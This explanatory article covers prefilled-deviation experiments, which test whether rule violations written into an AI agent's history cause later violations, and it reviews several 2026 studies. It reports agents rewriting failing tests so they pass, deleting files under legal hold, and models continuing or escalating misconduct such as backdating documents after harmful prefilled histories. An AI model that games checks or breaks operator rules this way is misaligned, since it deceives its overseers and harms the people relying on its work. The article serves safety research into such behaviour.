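# Prefilled-deviation experiments on whether an AI agent's past violations cause later ones

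## Why violations that cluster need not cause one another

Prefilled-deviation experiments test whether breaking a rule once makes an AI agent more likely to break rules again. An agent is a language model that works through a task in steps. At each step, it calls a tool, such as a command line or a web browser, reads the result and chooses what to do next. Its only memory of the run is its history, a record of instructions, messages, actions and tool results that it reads before every step. A prefill is text that someone else writes into this history as if the model had produced it. Researchers edit the history by adding a step in which the agent appears to have broken a rule, or by removing one in which it really did. They then compare what the agent does next with what it does from an otherwise identical history.

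In a hypothetical run, a company tells an agent to repair a fault in its invoicing software and to leave the test files alone. These files contain tests, which are small programs that check whether the software works correctly. At step 6 a test keeps failing, and the agent rewrites the test so that it passes. At step 14 another test fails, and the agent does the same. Each edit is a violation, meaning a step that breaks a rule that the agent's instructions set or that anyone would expect it to follow.

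The first edit may have caused the second. By step 14 the history shows the agent rewriting a test and carrying on as normal, and language models tend to continue a text in keeping with what came before. But both edits may instead have come from a problem that was there from the start of the run. The fault may have been impossible to fix within the rules, or the instruction about test files may have been deep in a long document and had little effect on the model. In that case the agent would have rewritten the second test whether or not it had touched the first.

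If an agent's first violation causes the second, an operator can protect the rest of the run by deleting the first from the history. If something present from the start of the run caused both, deleting the first violation won't help, although it is still a useful warning.

### State dependence and heterogeneity

Economists faced the same question about unemployment. People who have been out of work are more likely than others to be out of work again, and *Heterogeneity and State Dependence* (Heckman, 1981) distinguishes two explanations. Under true state dependence, unemployment changes a person's preferences, prices or constraints, so they later behave differently from an otherwise identical person who was never unemployed. Under heterogeneity, people differ from the start in lasting, unmeasured ways, and past unemployment only indicates who was already at higher risk. Heckman called the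 resulting pattern spurious state dependence. The distinction matters for unemployment policy much as it does for agents. A short-term jobs programme lowers unemployment for years if being out of work makes people more likely to be unemployed later, but has no long-term effect if the pattern comes only from existing differences between people.

For agents, the hazard is the probability of a violation at a given step. State dependence means that a past violation changes the hazard at later steps. Heterogeneity means that runs start with different hazards, so violations cluster in some runs even if none affects another.

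Heckman used urns to explain the difference between heterogeneity and state dependence. Each person draws balls from an urn, and a red ball means that the event happens. Under heterogeneity, the mix of colours differs from person to person, and every ball goes back after the draw. Under state dependence, everyone starts with the same mix, but extra red balls are added to a person's urn whenever they draw a red one. He also described a drifting urn, in which a random portion of the balls is swapped for new ones after every draw, whatever colour was drawn. A red ball from a drifting urn is a sign that the next may be red too, and a weaker sign about later draws, but drawing it doesn't affect what the urn will contain.

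The distinction is much older than Heckman's paper. Greenwood and Yule (1920), in *An Inquiry into the Nature of Frequency Distributions Representative of Multiple Happenings*, studied repeated accidents among factory workers and repeated cases of disease within households. They asked whether one event changes the chance of another or whether some people are more susceptible from the start, and thought both were probably at work. Later statisticians called the first "true" contagion and the second "apparent" contagion.

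### Clustering without any causation

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 agent runs, no violation affects another. The chance of a violation at each step is 2% in 500 of the runs and 30% in the other 500.

At the first step, 160 runs break a rule, 10 from the low-hazard half and 150 from the high-hazard half. At the second step, those 160 runs produce on average 45.2 further violations (0.2 from the low-hazard runs and 45 from the high-hazard runs), a rate of 28%. The other 840 runs, 490 low-hazard and 350 high-hazard, were clean at the first step and produce on average 114.8 violations at the second, a rate of 14%.

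A violation is therefore twice as likely after a violation as after a clean step. This is because 94% of the runs with a violation at the first step belong to the high-hazard half, compared with 42% of the runs without one. Deleting the first violation from every history would not change any run's hazard.

### What the HISTORY-ECHOES study measured

In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) measured this sort of clustering in conversations. Their framework, HISTORY-ECHOES, covers hallucination (here, any wrong answer to a factual question), refusal, and sycophancy (bending an answer to suit how sure or unsure the user claims to be). They ran three openly available models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, on six sets of questions, with 100 conversations of 20 turns for each pairing of model and question set. They labelled each reply by searching it for telltale phrases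 or for the correct answer, and a check of 900 replies by hand found that 6.5% of the labels were wrong.

They treated each conversation as a Markov chain with two states, behaviour present and behaviour absent, in which the chance of the next state depends only on the current one. The four transition probabilities form a two-by-two matrix. Its trace, the sum of the diagonal, is the chance that the behaviour follows itself plus the chance that its absence follows itself. If the behaviour appears with probability p whatever happened on the previous turn, the trace is p + (1 − p), which is 1. A higher trace means that states persist. The excess over 1 is the fraction of the starting state's effect that remains after each turn, so with a trace of 1.59 about a fifth of the effect remains after three turns, while with 1.12 hardly any remains after two.

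| Behaviour and question set | Similar questions side by side | Questions shuffled | Same question, different prior state (Llama only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination, Natural Questions | 1.13 | 1.00 | 1.03 |
| Hallucination, TriviaQA | 1.12 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| Refusal, SORRY-Bench | 1.57 | 1.09 | 1.17 |
| Refusal, Do-Not-Answer | 1.59 | 1.04 | 1.05 |
| Sycophancy, user right but unsure | 1.33 | 1.12 | 1.20 |
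| Sycophancy, user wrong but sure | 1.14 | 1.06 | 1.13 |

The main result, in the first column of figures, is that traces ranged from 1.12 to 1.59. For two closed models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, they ranged from 0.99 to 1.40 on the hallucination and sycophancy sets. Simhi and colleagues take traces above 1 as evidence of state dependence, meaning that the probability of the next state depends on the current one. In Heckman's terms, this dependence is only the pattern that needs explaining.

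In the 1,000 imaginary runs, the step after a violation is another violation 28.25% of the time, and the step after a clean step is also clean 86.33% of the time, so the trace is 1.15. This is slightly above the values for hallucination, even though nothing carries over from one step to the next in these runs. Wider differences between runs raise the trace further. If each run has a fixed hazard, and the hazards have mean m and variance v across runs, the trace without any causation is 1 + v / (m(1 − m)). If half the runs have a hazard of 10% and half have one of 90%, the trace is 1.64, higher than any value in the table. The size of the trace alone therefore cannot rule out heterogeneity.

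The way the association fades with distance is also weak evidence that earlier violations cause later ones. Simhi and colleagues found that the state one turn back made the largest difference, while the states two and three turns back made much smaller differences that were still above zero. The imaginary runs show the same decline. Their observed violation rate is 15 percentage points higher after a violation one step back. Given that violation, another one two steps back adds only 2 points, because the first already makes it nearly certain which half the run belongs to.

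The order of the questions is an obvious source of heterogeneity in the study. To make the conversations coherent, Simhi and colleagues arranged each set so that every question stood next to the one most similar to it, then cut the conversations from that sequence. Neighbouring questions are therefore likely to be similar in difficulty or offensiveness too. A model that refuses one request for help with a fraud will probably refuse the next, and would have refused that second request even if it had come first. This is an example of Heckman's drifting urn, because the hazard changes as the conversation moves from topic to topic, and each answer roughly indicates its current level. Refusal has the highest traces, as one would expect if the topic of a request largely determines whether a model will answer it.

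The researchers also measured internal activations in the three open models. They averaged the activations for turns with a behaviour and for turns without it, and found that the angle between the two averages tended to be larger when the trace was higher (a rank correlation of 0.78 across models and question sets). When they shuffled the questions, the angles stayed about the same, but the traces fell to between 1.00 and 1.12 and the correlation weakened.

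The influence of earlier answers and heterogeneity among the questions can each explain why the traces fall after shuffling, so the fall favours neither explanation. If earlier answers shape later ones, a refusal three lines up is a precedent for a similar request but has little bearing on an unrelated one. Under heterogeneity, neighbouring questions no longer share a difficulty after shuffling, so one answer does little to predict the next. What remains after shuffling is more interesting, because similarity between neighbours can hardly account for it, but it is small. The largest values are 1.12 for one sycophancy set and 1.09 for one refusal set, with spreads of 0.06 and 0.11, and nothing remains for hallucination.

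A further test came closer to separating the two explanations. Simhi and colleagues cut the pool to 200 questions, so that each appeared in many conversations, and compared Llama's answers to the same question after each state of the previous turn. The two rates of persistence then added up to between 1.03 and 1.20. The difficulty of the question cannot directly produce the excess over 1, since each question appears after both states. Some influence of the history is hard to deny. The models always chose the most probable next word, so the same input should produce the same answer each time, but 9% to 33% of the repeated questions produced the behaviour in some conversations and not in others.

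It is unclear which part of the history is responsible, because the preceding state arose from whatever came earlier in the conversation and was not assigned experimentally. An early exchange that makes the model more cautious could lead it to refuse both the seventh and eighth requests, even if the seventh refusal had no effect on the eighth. Each conversation did open with a prefilled exchange (in the refusal sets, the model's supposed reply was "I refuse to answer that question"), but every conversation in a set had the same one, so there was nothing to compare it with.

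### Why more records of the same kind do not help

A larger sample need not settle the question, as statisticians found when they studied accidents. Bates and Neyman (1952), in *Contributions to the Theory of Accident Proneness*, compared two models. In one, each person has their own constant accident rate. In the other, due to the mathematician George Pólya, each accident changes the chance of the next. They had expected the models to imply very different distributions of accidents per driver in a year. Neyman (1979), in *Some Memorable Incidents in Probabilistic/Statistical Studies*, recalls that both gave the same distribution, the negative binomial, and that the finding came as "a little shock". William Feller had made the general point in 1943, according to the review by Coly, Yao and colleagues (2016), *Distributions to model overdispersed count data*. Yearly totals from a million drivers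 would distinguish the models no better than totals from a thousand, because both models imply the same distribution.

More detailed records help, up to a point. Neyman notes that counting each driver's accidents in a second year is enough to tell those two models apart. For agents, the corresponding step is to look at the order of events within each run. In the imaginary runs, the hazard stays constant within each run, so in any single long run a violation is no more common after another violation than after a clean step. The clustering therefore disappears once each run has its own baseline. Heckman recommends the same approach for people, either using one person's history at a time or allowing each person a separate intercept.

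The remedy fails when the hazard drifts within a run, as it surely does in agents' work. A task has easy stretches and stretches where every test fails. If steps 5 to 15 of the invoicing job are the hard part, violations will bunch there even if none of them causes another. In the extreme case, each run follows a hidden schedule that sets the hazard of every step in advance at either 0 or 100%. Such schedules can reproduce any pattern of violations without any violation affecting another. Observation alone therefore can't show whether violations cause later ones unless one assumes something about how hazards drift. Heckman made such an assumption in studying married women's employment. He still found an effect of past work among women beyond their childbearing years, but he also found that methods that handled heterogeneity less well greatly overstated it.

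His definition of state dependence refers to an otherwise identical individual who did not have the experience. Researchers can't find such a counterpart for a bus driver, but they can create one for an agent because its history is text. A researcher can copy the invoicing run up to step 5, add a step in which the agent rewrites the failing test to one copy and a step in which it leaves the test alone to the other, and have the same model continue from each many times. Both copies contain the badly placed instruction, and both have the hard stretch of the task still ahead. Because the researcher chooses which copy contains the violation, preferably at random, its presence no longer indicates what kind of run this is. If the agent then rewrites the second test equally often from either copy, the first edit did not make the second more likely.

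## What inserting a violation at random measures, and the controls it needs

In a prefilled-deviation experiment, two copies of a run differ only at step k, where the researcher has written a violation into one and a compliant step into the other. The carryover effect, C, is the later violation rate after the violation minus the later violation rate after the compliant step:

C = P(V | step k set to a violation) − P(V | step k set to a compliant step)

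V is a later violation, either at one chosen step or at any step after k. If the invoicing agent rewrites a second test in 22% of runs after an inserted rewrite of the first test, and in 10% of runs after a step that leaves the first test alone, then C is the difference between the two rates, 12 percentage points.

Heterogeneity alone does not produce a carryover effect. Suppose a researcher inserted a violation into a random half of the 1,000 imaginary runs, in which no violation affects another, and a compliant step into the rest. The two halves would contain about the same number of high-hazard runs, so both would have a violation rate of about 16% at the next step, and C would be close to zero.

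The size of C depends on which later steps the researcher counts. At step k + 1, C reflects only the inserted step. Over the rest of the run, it also includes chains in which the inserted violation causes a second and the second causes a third. C is also an average over the histories the researcher chose, so an effect measured in runs where every test is failing may not appear in easier runs. The effect of removing a real violation also may not be equal and opposite to the effect of inserting one into a clean history.

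### Running the experiment

An experiment begins with a branch point, the step at which the copies of a run separate. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, used the benchmark AgentCE-Bench, in which an agent queries tools to fill the slots of a plan. They froze 319 runs two-thirds of the way through, after the agent had stored a wrong value, and saved the environment along with the history. To check that a frozen run restarts where it stopped, they restored 200 other states several times under a fixed script. Every copy of a given state ended identically.

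Next, the researcher writes the arms, which are the versions of step k under comparison. Handwritten steps are easy to match with each other but may have little effect on the model. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) inserted sentences into models' reasoning to try to prevent blackmail in a fictional scenario. The blackmail rate hardly changed when the sentences were handwritten, came from other models, or came from the same model in another context. Sentences that the model itself produced at that point had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating the blackmail. The team got these by sampling repeatedly and keeping the sentences with the right meaning.

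The same method could supply violations. A researcher would sample step k until the agent broke the rule, then keep that step. This takes about 50 attempts if the agent breaks the rule 2% of the time. A sampled violation usually comes with reasoning, though, and a remark such as "this fault can't be fixed" could affect later steps by itself. The remark therefore needs to appear in both the violation and compliant arms, or in neither.

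Ning, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *When Actions Go Off-Task*, used a compromise to build a test set for agents that operate computers. A language model picked a harmful side goal, such as deleting a particular file, and a point in a normal run where the agent might drift towards it. The researchers had an agent carry out the side goal as a separate task, spliced its actions into the normal run and checked every result by hand. The inserted actions were therefore ones an agent had really taken, though in a different history.

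Researchers can also leave step k to the agent and change only what it faces there. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents*, gave small models queues of ten requests, for example to delete ten old files. The seventh file was under a legal hold, so deleting it was a violation. The third was an ordinary file in one arm and, in the other, a file whose legal hold the legal department had lifted. The agents did not always delete the third file when its hold had been lifted (Qwen3.5-4B carried out the equivalent request in 66% of runs), but the researchers kept every run in its original arm. Dropping the runs where the agent didn't delete the file would have left that arm with the runs in which the agent was most inclined to delete files, which would have brought back the heterogeneity that the design had removed.

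If each scenario goes to only one arm, researchers have to choose at random which scenarios get the violation. Histories can be copied, though, so researchers usually put every scenario through every arm. Randomising the order of the runs is still useful, because companies sometimes update a model during an experiment. Pakhomov and colleagues randomised the order in their experiment.

Each arm then needs many continuations, because a model that samples its words can act differently each time it continues the same history. Macar and colleagues drew 100 for each sentence they tested. Some methods for tracing agents' failures change one step and rerun what follows. *CausalFlow* (2026) describes how to search for steps that, when replaced, turn a failed run into a successful one. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) describes a method that deletes one search result and attributes any later difference to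 the deletion. That attribution is justified only if the rerun would have repeated the original exactly without the deletion, or if the researcher averages over many reruns.

The compliant or unedited arm needs fresh continuations too. *ToolAnchor* (Liu, Bi and colleagues, 2026) took 100 failed runs on each of two search benchmarks and had a stronger model replace one decision in each run. Success rose from zero to between 6% and 23%, depending on the benchmark and the stronger model. But when the agent resumed from the original history with no decision replaced, 4% of the runs on one benchmark and 11% on the other succeeded. Similarly, if an experimenter selected runs with two violations, edited the first and compared the new continuations with the original runs, the second violation would appear less often even if the first had no effect on it.

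Another approach reuses the original run's random draws. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) describes a method that replays an agent under an edited prompt with the same sampling noise, and estimates the noise in the environment from the original run. The method estimates what would have happened in one particular run, while C is an average over many runs. It also requires control over how the model samples, which users of commercial models rarely have.

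The judge of the continuations should not know which arm they came from. The tested agent is a poor choice of judge. In *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026), models rated an action as safer or more correct when it appeared in their own earlier turn than when a user presented it in a new conversation. Tian and colleagues needed no judge for the outcome, because a program could check the agent's tool call to see whether the agent had acted on the restricted item.

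Blind judging doesn't help if the inserted step changes what the rules permit later. Tian and colleagues therefore showed the restricted item to two language models after each version of the history, and both classified acting on it as a violation every time. An action's meaning can also change with context. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) gives the example of an option labelled "2" that is cautious in one situation and means facing a lion in another. Judges should label what an action does in its context, because matching its wording across arms is not enough.

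### The record of a violation and its consequences

When an agent deletes an audit log, its history now contains the deletion, and the log is gone. Seeing the deletion there might make the agent more willing to delete other files. Losing the log might also lead to violations, for instance if the agent can no longer look up an error and resorts to a forbidden shortcut. It might also prevent some, since the agent can't delete the same log again.

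Pakhomov and colleagues call these two parts of an agent's situation the record and the world. A researcher can change either or both, and that choice determines what the comparison with an ordinary compliant step estimates.

| Design | Record | World | What the comparison estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the text only | Log deleted | Log still there | Effect of the record, plus any effect of the mismatch |
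| Execute the step | Log deleted | Log gone | Total effect of the violation |
| Change the world only | Compliant step | Log gone | Effect of the consequences, plus any effect of the mismatch |

The mismatch can matter a great deal. In a second experiment, Pakhomov and colleagues used AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write code to operate simulated everyday apps. They froze 65 runs at the first successful change to the apps' database, then independently varied whether the history showed a success or failure message and whether the database contained the change. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 continued from all four combinations.

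When the change was missing, the agents completed 28% of tasks after the success message and 45% after the failure message. When the change was in place, they completed 49% after the success message and 38% after the failure message. Completion rates therefore differed by only about 3 points between the two conditions where the message was accurate, while a false success message reduced completion the most.

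Editing only the text to insert a violation produces the same kind of false success. The history shows that the log was deleted, but the agent can list the folder and find it still there. In the AppWorld runs with a success message, the agents repeated the original request 53% of the time when the change was missing and 10% when it was present. If the request had been to delete a log, a judge would have counted each repeat as a new violation, although the agent may only have been finishing a job that seemed to have failed. The figures show that a text-only edit can produce repeats for reasons unrelated to precedent, but not how often this would happen with violations, because these were ordinary database changes that broke no rule.

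Executing the step avoids the contradiction. Liu and colleagues had the environment carry out the replacement decision and return a real result, and the agent continued from there. The stronger model wrote the replacement without seeing the rest of the run, so the edit could not leak information from later steps.

The drawback of executing the inserted step is that the arms soon face different situations. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) tried to build matched pairs of runs by web-browsing agents and found that the two runs were no longer comparable after a single step. The arms' overall violation rates can still be compared fairly because the branch point was the same, but any difference includes the effects of everything that followed from the executed step.

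The right design depends on what the result is for. An operator who wants to know how much trouble one violation leads to needs the total effect. The effect of the record alone is closer to the idea that breaking a rule sets a precedent, and an operator can undo it by editing the history. An experiment can isolate this effect by using a violation that leaves the world almost unchanged, such as opening a forbidden file that turns out to be empty.

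Experiments without a working environment avoid the mismatch in another way. In each of the 100 scenarios in *History Anchors* (Rodríguez Salgado, 2026), a model reads a description of three past actions and picks one of four next actions, and nothing is executed. But the described actions still have consequences within the scenario. In one scenario, the past actions include paying for a leaked exam, so the model already has the exam when it chooses. This makes it hard to separate the effect of having broken a rule from the effect of having the exam.

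### Controls and the explanations they rule out

The basic control is a **compliant step**, such as the invoicing agent working on the software and leaving the failing test alone. Without it, a high violation rate after an inserted violation could come from the situation alone. In Rodríguez Salgado's scenarios, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview chose a harmful action 76% of the time after three harmful past actions, under a neutral instruction. He tested all-safe histories only with an added sentence telling the model to stay consistent with its past behaviour, so the 76% has no compliant baseline. With that sentence, the model chose a harmful action 4% of the time after three safe actions and 100% of the time after two safe actions and a harmful one. This gives a carryover effect of 96 points, but only for a model told to be consistent.

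A difference between these two arms could also mean that the compliant step makes the agent more careful. Adding an arm with a **neutral step**, such as listing a folder's contents, helps to tell whether the violation raised the hazard or the compliant step lowered it. But neutral steps can also have effects. When Pakhomov and colleagues added a note with no useful content to the history, the agents' success on AgentCE-Bench changed by only 0.4 points (interval −1.4 to 2.3), but a similar note raised Claude Sonnet 5's task success on AppWorld by 6.7 points (2.4 to 12.1). An arm with nothing inserted is therefore also worth including.

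Some inserted violations are also bad work, and seeing bad work in its history may lead an agent to produce more. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, had models look up numbers in a list and keep a running total, and replaced their earlier answers with ones containing a chosen share of errors. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Larger models were affected too, although Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer were not. The task had no rules to break, so the decline cannot be a loss of respect for rules. Comparing an inserted violation with an inserted **honest mistake**, such as a faulty change to the invoicing code within the agent's instructions, tests whether the violation has an effect beyond that of bad work.

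A violation in the history might influence the agent no matter who committed it. To test this, a researcher can attribute **the same act to another agent**. Khullar and colleagues' results suggest moving the act out of the agent's own turn, not just relabeling it. Telling a model who wrote a text had little effect on its ratings, but placing the text in the model's own earlier turn had a large effect. In one setting, this placement made a model five times more likely to approve a code change that followed a malicious instruction. However, they measured ratings of an action already taken, and a model that rates a violation leniently won't necessarily commit another. Moving the act also changes who appears to be speaking, and models may give more weight to a user's message than to their own earlier text.

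The agent may be repeating an action whether or not a rule forbids it. A version with **permission** keeps the action but removes the violation. In this version, the company tells the invoicing agent that it may rewrite the first test but no others. This control is important because Tian and colleagues found that violations at the seventh item rose in all 13 models they tested, even though the agents had handled the lifted hold correctly. Nemotron-3.5, the most affected, went from 84 violations in 1,536 runs to 813. A permitted action that closely resembled the forbidden one usually had a larger effect than other permitted actions.

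An inserted violation could therefore have a large carryover effect compared with an ordinary step, even if breaking the rule contributed nothing. To isolate the effect of rule-breaking, an experiment has to compare the forbidden act with the same act done with permission. Tian and colleagues did not make this comparison, because neither of their main arms contained an earlier violation.

**Equal length and topic** control for two further explanations. Longer histories can make models less reliable, whatever the histories contain. In Sinha and colleagues' experiment, some of the models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start even when every earlier answer was correct. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026), a study of banking agents, found violations in 11.1% of cases with a long, harmless record about the customer added and 9.6% without it. That difference is small, but some of the effects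 researchers hope to detect are also small. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) describes tests comparing inserted text with irrelevant text, which earlier studies had not done.

Pakhomov and colleagues made their notes exactly equal in length, measured in tokens, the units of text that a model reads. The violating and compliant steps should also match in topic. A step about rewriting a test draws the agent's attention to the test files, so the compliant step should mention those files too.

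The hardest condition to arrange is an **equal later opportunity** to violate. Suppose the invoicing agent has 20 steps. After an inserted rewrite makes the first test pass, the agent soon reaches the second failing test. In the compliant arm, it may still be working on the first test when the steps run out. More runs in the violating arm would then contain a later violation simply because more of them reached the second test. In Pakhomov and colleagues' experiment on AgentCE-Bench, for example, the share of continuations that used up the step limit ranged from 60% to 80% across arms.

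Comparing only the runs that reach the second test can introduce a new bias, because the compliant runs that get there may have had easier faults. Dividing violations by attempts has a similar weakness. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) studies agents that move files, some of them locked, and notes that the violation rate per attempt depends on which files an agent chooses to move. Counting every file at every turn as an opportunity is better, but the agents' earlier commands still affect which opportunities arise. The surest remedy is to set in advance the choice that agents will face later. Rodríguez Salgado gave every model the same four options, and Tian and colleagues put the restricted item seventh in every queue.

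### How many runs, and how many scenarios

In the invoicing example, the violation rate was 22% after an inserted violation and 10% after a compliant step, a difference of 12 points. With 200 independent runs per arm, the standard error of the difference is √(0.22 × 0.78/200 + 0.10 × 0.90/200), or 3.6 points. The 95% interval is 12 ± 1.96 × 3.6, or about 5 to 19 points.

Runs of the same scenario are not independent, though. Suppose each arm has its own 20 scenarios, with 10 runs of each, and 30% of the variance in outcomes lies between scenarios (an intraclass correlation of 0.3). The variance of each arm's rate is then larger by a factor of 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.3, or 3.7. Each arm's 200 runs contain only as much information as 54 independent ones. The interval widens to about −2 to 26 points, which includes zero, so the experiment can no longer rule out that the inserted violation had no effect.

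Even if each scenario were run 1,000 times, this design's interval would extend from just below zero to 24 points, because one arm may have received the 20 scenarios in which agents break more rules.

Using the same scenarios in both arms removes this possibility. A scenario that tempts the agent raises the violation rate in both arms, and most of the increase cancels when the researcher subtracts one rate from the other within each scenario. The researcher then uses the 20 differences as the data points. If the scenarios' true violation rates have standard deviations s₁ and s₀ in the two arms and a correlation of r between them, the variance of the true differences is s₁² + s₀² − 2r s₁s₀. A higher r reduces this variance and makes the estimated effect more precise.

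| 200 runs per arm, violation rates of 22% and 10% | 95% interval for the difference, in points |
|---|---|
| All runs independent | 5 to 19 |
| 20 different scenarios in each arm | −2 to 26 |
| Same 20 scenarios, r = 0.5 | 1 to 23 |
| Same 20 scenarios, r = 0.8 | 4 to 20 |

With so few scenarios, a t-distribution would make the last three intervals slightly wider.

Pairing helps less when the compliant control arm has almost no violations, because the two arms then share little variation to cancel. For Qwen3.5-4B, Tian and colleagues counted 2 violations in 192 control runs and 58 in 192 runs with the lifted restriction, a difference of 29 percentage points. Treating the runs as independent would give an interval of about 23 to 36 points. The researchers instead resampled whole groups of runs and got 14 to 46 points, even though both arms used the same 24 groups. The remaining spread came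 mostly from differences between groups, since the earlier permitted action had a much stronger effect in some than in others. More runs of the same queues would do little to narrow such an interval, so a researcher would need more scenarios.

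## Agents given a history that already contains violations

Three studies from 2026 placed violations in a model's history and recorded what the model did next. In all three, some models continued the misconduct and others stopped. It is harder to tell whether the earlier violations caused the later ones, because only Rodríguez Salgado's *History Anchors* included a compliant history, and only under one of its two instructions. The other two studies compared their results with runs that the models had carried out themselves from the start.

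### Three harmful actions and one choice

Rodríguez Salgado wrote his 100 scenarios by hand, ten for each of ten fields, including finance, healthcare and research integrity. The past actions in each scenario get progressively worse. In the exam scenario, the model has joined a chat to ask for leaked material, paid for a packet and used it to plan its studying. It can then tell the instructor, seal the packet and ask for a ruling, quietly carry on, or share answers with allies. Of the four options in every scenario, two are safe, one continues the misconduct and one escalates it.

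He gave the scenarios to 17 models twice, once with the neutral instruction and once with the added sentence about staying consistent with the history. He switched off the models' reasoning where he could and ran them at temperature 0, at which a model gives its most probable answer instead of sampling one.

Under the neutral instruction, six models never chose a harmful action: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini. With the extra sentence, all of them except Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini chose one in 91% to 98% of scenarios. The table gives the share of harmful choices after three harmful past actions. Its last column comes from a second experiment, in which Rodríguez Salgado kept the extra sentence and varied the number of harmful past actions from zero to three.

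| Model | Neutral instruction | Consistency sentence, main experiment | Consistency sentence, dose experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 98% | at least 95% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 96% | at least 95% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 91% | about 70% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0% | 22% | 5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 14% | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 4% | 7% | 3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 40% | 76% | 84% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 48% | 98% | at least 95% |
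| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 76% | 100% | at least 95% |

After three safe actions, no model chose a harmful option more than 8% of the time, so the extra sentence alone causes little harmful behavior. After one harmful action, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview chose a harmful option 100% of the time, and Gemini 3 Flash Preview and both DeepSeek models did so at least 72% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 44% after one harmful action and 98% after two. GPT-5.5 stayed at 3% or below after one, then reached 76% after two.

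Most of these effects are very large, and they are carryover effects in the full sense because the compliant histories came with the same instruction. But the harmful actions always came last in the sequence, so every history that contained one also ended with one. A model that responded only to the latest action would show the full effect after one harmful action, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did. Sonnet and GPT-5.5 must have responded to more of the history, because their rates kept rising as harmful actions were added, even though the latest action was harmful each time. The design can't show whether an early violation followed by two safe actions would have an effect. The histories also contained at most three harmful actions, far fewer than the hundreds of examples that attackers use in many-shot jailbreaking.

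The extra sentence also changes what the history means, because a model told to keep to the strategy in its history has to infer its instructions from that history. After three harmful actions, the instruction is in effect to do harm, and a model that continues may simply be obeying it. The differences between models fit this reading. The sentence raised GPT-5.5's rate by 96 points, GPT-5.4 mini's by 22 and GPT-5.4 nano's by 3, and the smallest Claude model was also the least affected of the Claude models. Rodríguez Salgado suggests that larger models are better at extrapolating from the history. They may also be better at following instructions, which would produce the same pattern. Ordering the model to pick a harmful option, without giving it a harmful history, would help distinguish the two explanations.

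He also emphasises that models often escalated the violation instead of just continuing it. In one scenario, a student has been discarding inconvenient survey responses and the advisor asks for the raw data. With the extra sentence, 13 of the 17 models chose a harmful option, and nine of those chose to backdate a document so that the exclusions looked planned. But his average harm scores imply that escalation was unusual overall. Continuing always scores 7 and escalating 10. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose harm in all 100 scenarios and averaged 7.60, so it must have continued in 80 and escalated in 20. By the same calculation, Sonnet 4.6 escalated in only 5 of its 98 harmful choices.

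### The missing arm under the neutral instruction

The neutral instruction is more relevant to whether one violation leads to another, since few operators tell an agent to stay consistent with its past actions. But that condition had no all-safe history for comparison, so Gemini's 76% could come from the three harmful actions, the situation at the end of the scenario, or the way the options were laid out.

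The layout affected the results. When Rodríguez Salgado changed only the order of the four options, Gemini's rate under the neutral instruction fell from 76% to 47%, and DeepSeek V4 Pro's fell from 48% to 42%. It is unknown how much of Gemini's remaining 47% is due to the history and how much to the situation. Gemini's 4% after three safe actions can't replace the missing baseline, because the extra sentence in that arm was an instruction to keep acting safely. Running the missing arm on all 17 models would have taken 1,700 calls, in a study that by his estimate used about 14,400.

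Tian and colleagues cite the study as showing that prefilled unsafe actions steer models towards unsafe choices. The dose experiment supports this for models instructed to be consistent. The claim is plausible but untested for Gemini and DeepSeek under the neutral instruction.

An arm with an all-safe history would need some care because the final question is the same whatever the history. In the exam scenario, a classmate would ask whether the model will *keep* using the packet, which may make little sense after three safe actions. A model could then choose the safe option because the harmful one doesn't fit the story.

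By Rodríguez Salgado's description, the last two columns of the table report the same condition, with three harmful actions and the consistency sentence. Yet Opus 4.7 chose harm 91% of the time in one experiment and about 70% in the other, and GPT-5.4 mini did so 22% and 5% of the time. Each figure comes from 100 scenarios, so these gaps are between three and four standard errors, too large to attribute to chance. He takes the lower figure for Opus as a sign that it responds to harmful histories more gradually than Sonnet, but this can't explain why the same condition gave two results. Perhaps the wording of the histories differed, or the providers changed something between runs. The jumps from 0% to above 90% are far larger than this discrepancy, but smaller differences between models, such as the one between Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini, are not.

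### What a rate of zero can rule out

The six models that scored 0% under the neutral instruction also had no compliant control, but its absence matters less for them. The carryover effect is the violation rate after an inserted violation minus the rate after a compliant step. The second rate can't be negative, so the effect can't be larger than the first. If an agent almost never breaks a rule after an inserted violation, the insertion can't have raised its rate by much.

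A result of 0 harmful choices in 100 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, because a model with that rate would still make 100 harmless choices in a row about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ = 0.048). In general, 0 out of n is compatible with a rate of up to about 3/n. GPT-5.5 also made no harmful choices in 300 runs with the options in new positions, which would lower the limit to 1% if the runs were independent. But these runs used the same 100 scenarios three times each, so they provide little evidence about how GPT-5.5 would behave in new ones.

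An effect below this limit could still matter in a long run. If an inserted violation raised the chance of another from 0.1% to 1% per step, an agent that took 100 further steps would have a 63% chance of at least one more violation, compared with 10% without the insertion. An experiment with 100 single-step runs would probably miss this increase. At a true rate of 0.1%, a researcher would need about 3,000 such runs to have a 95% chance of seeing even one violation.

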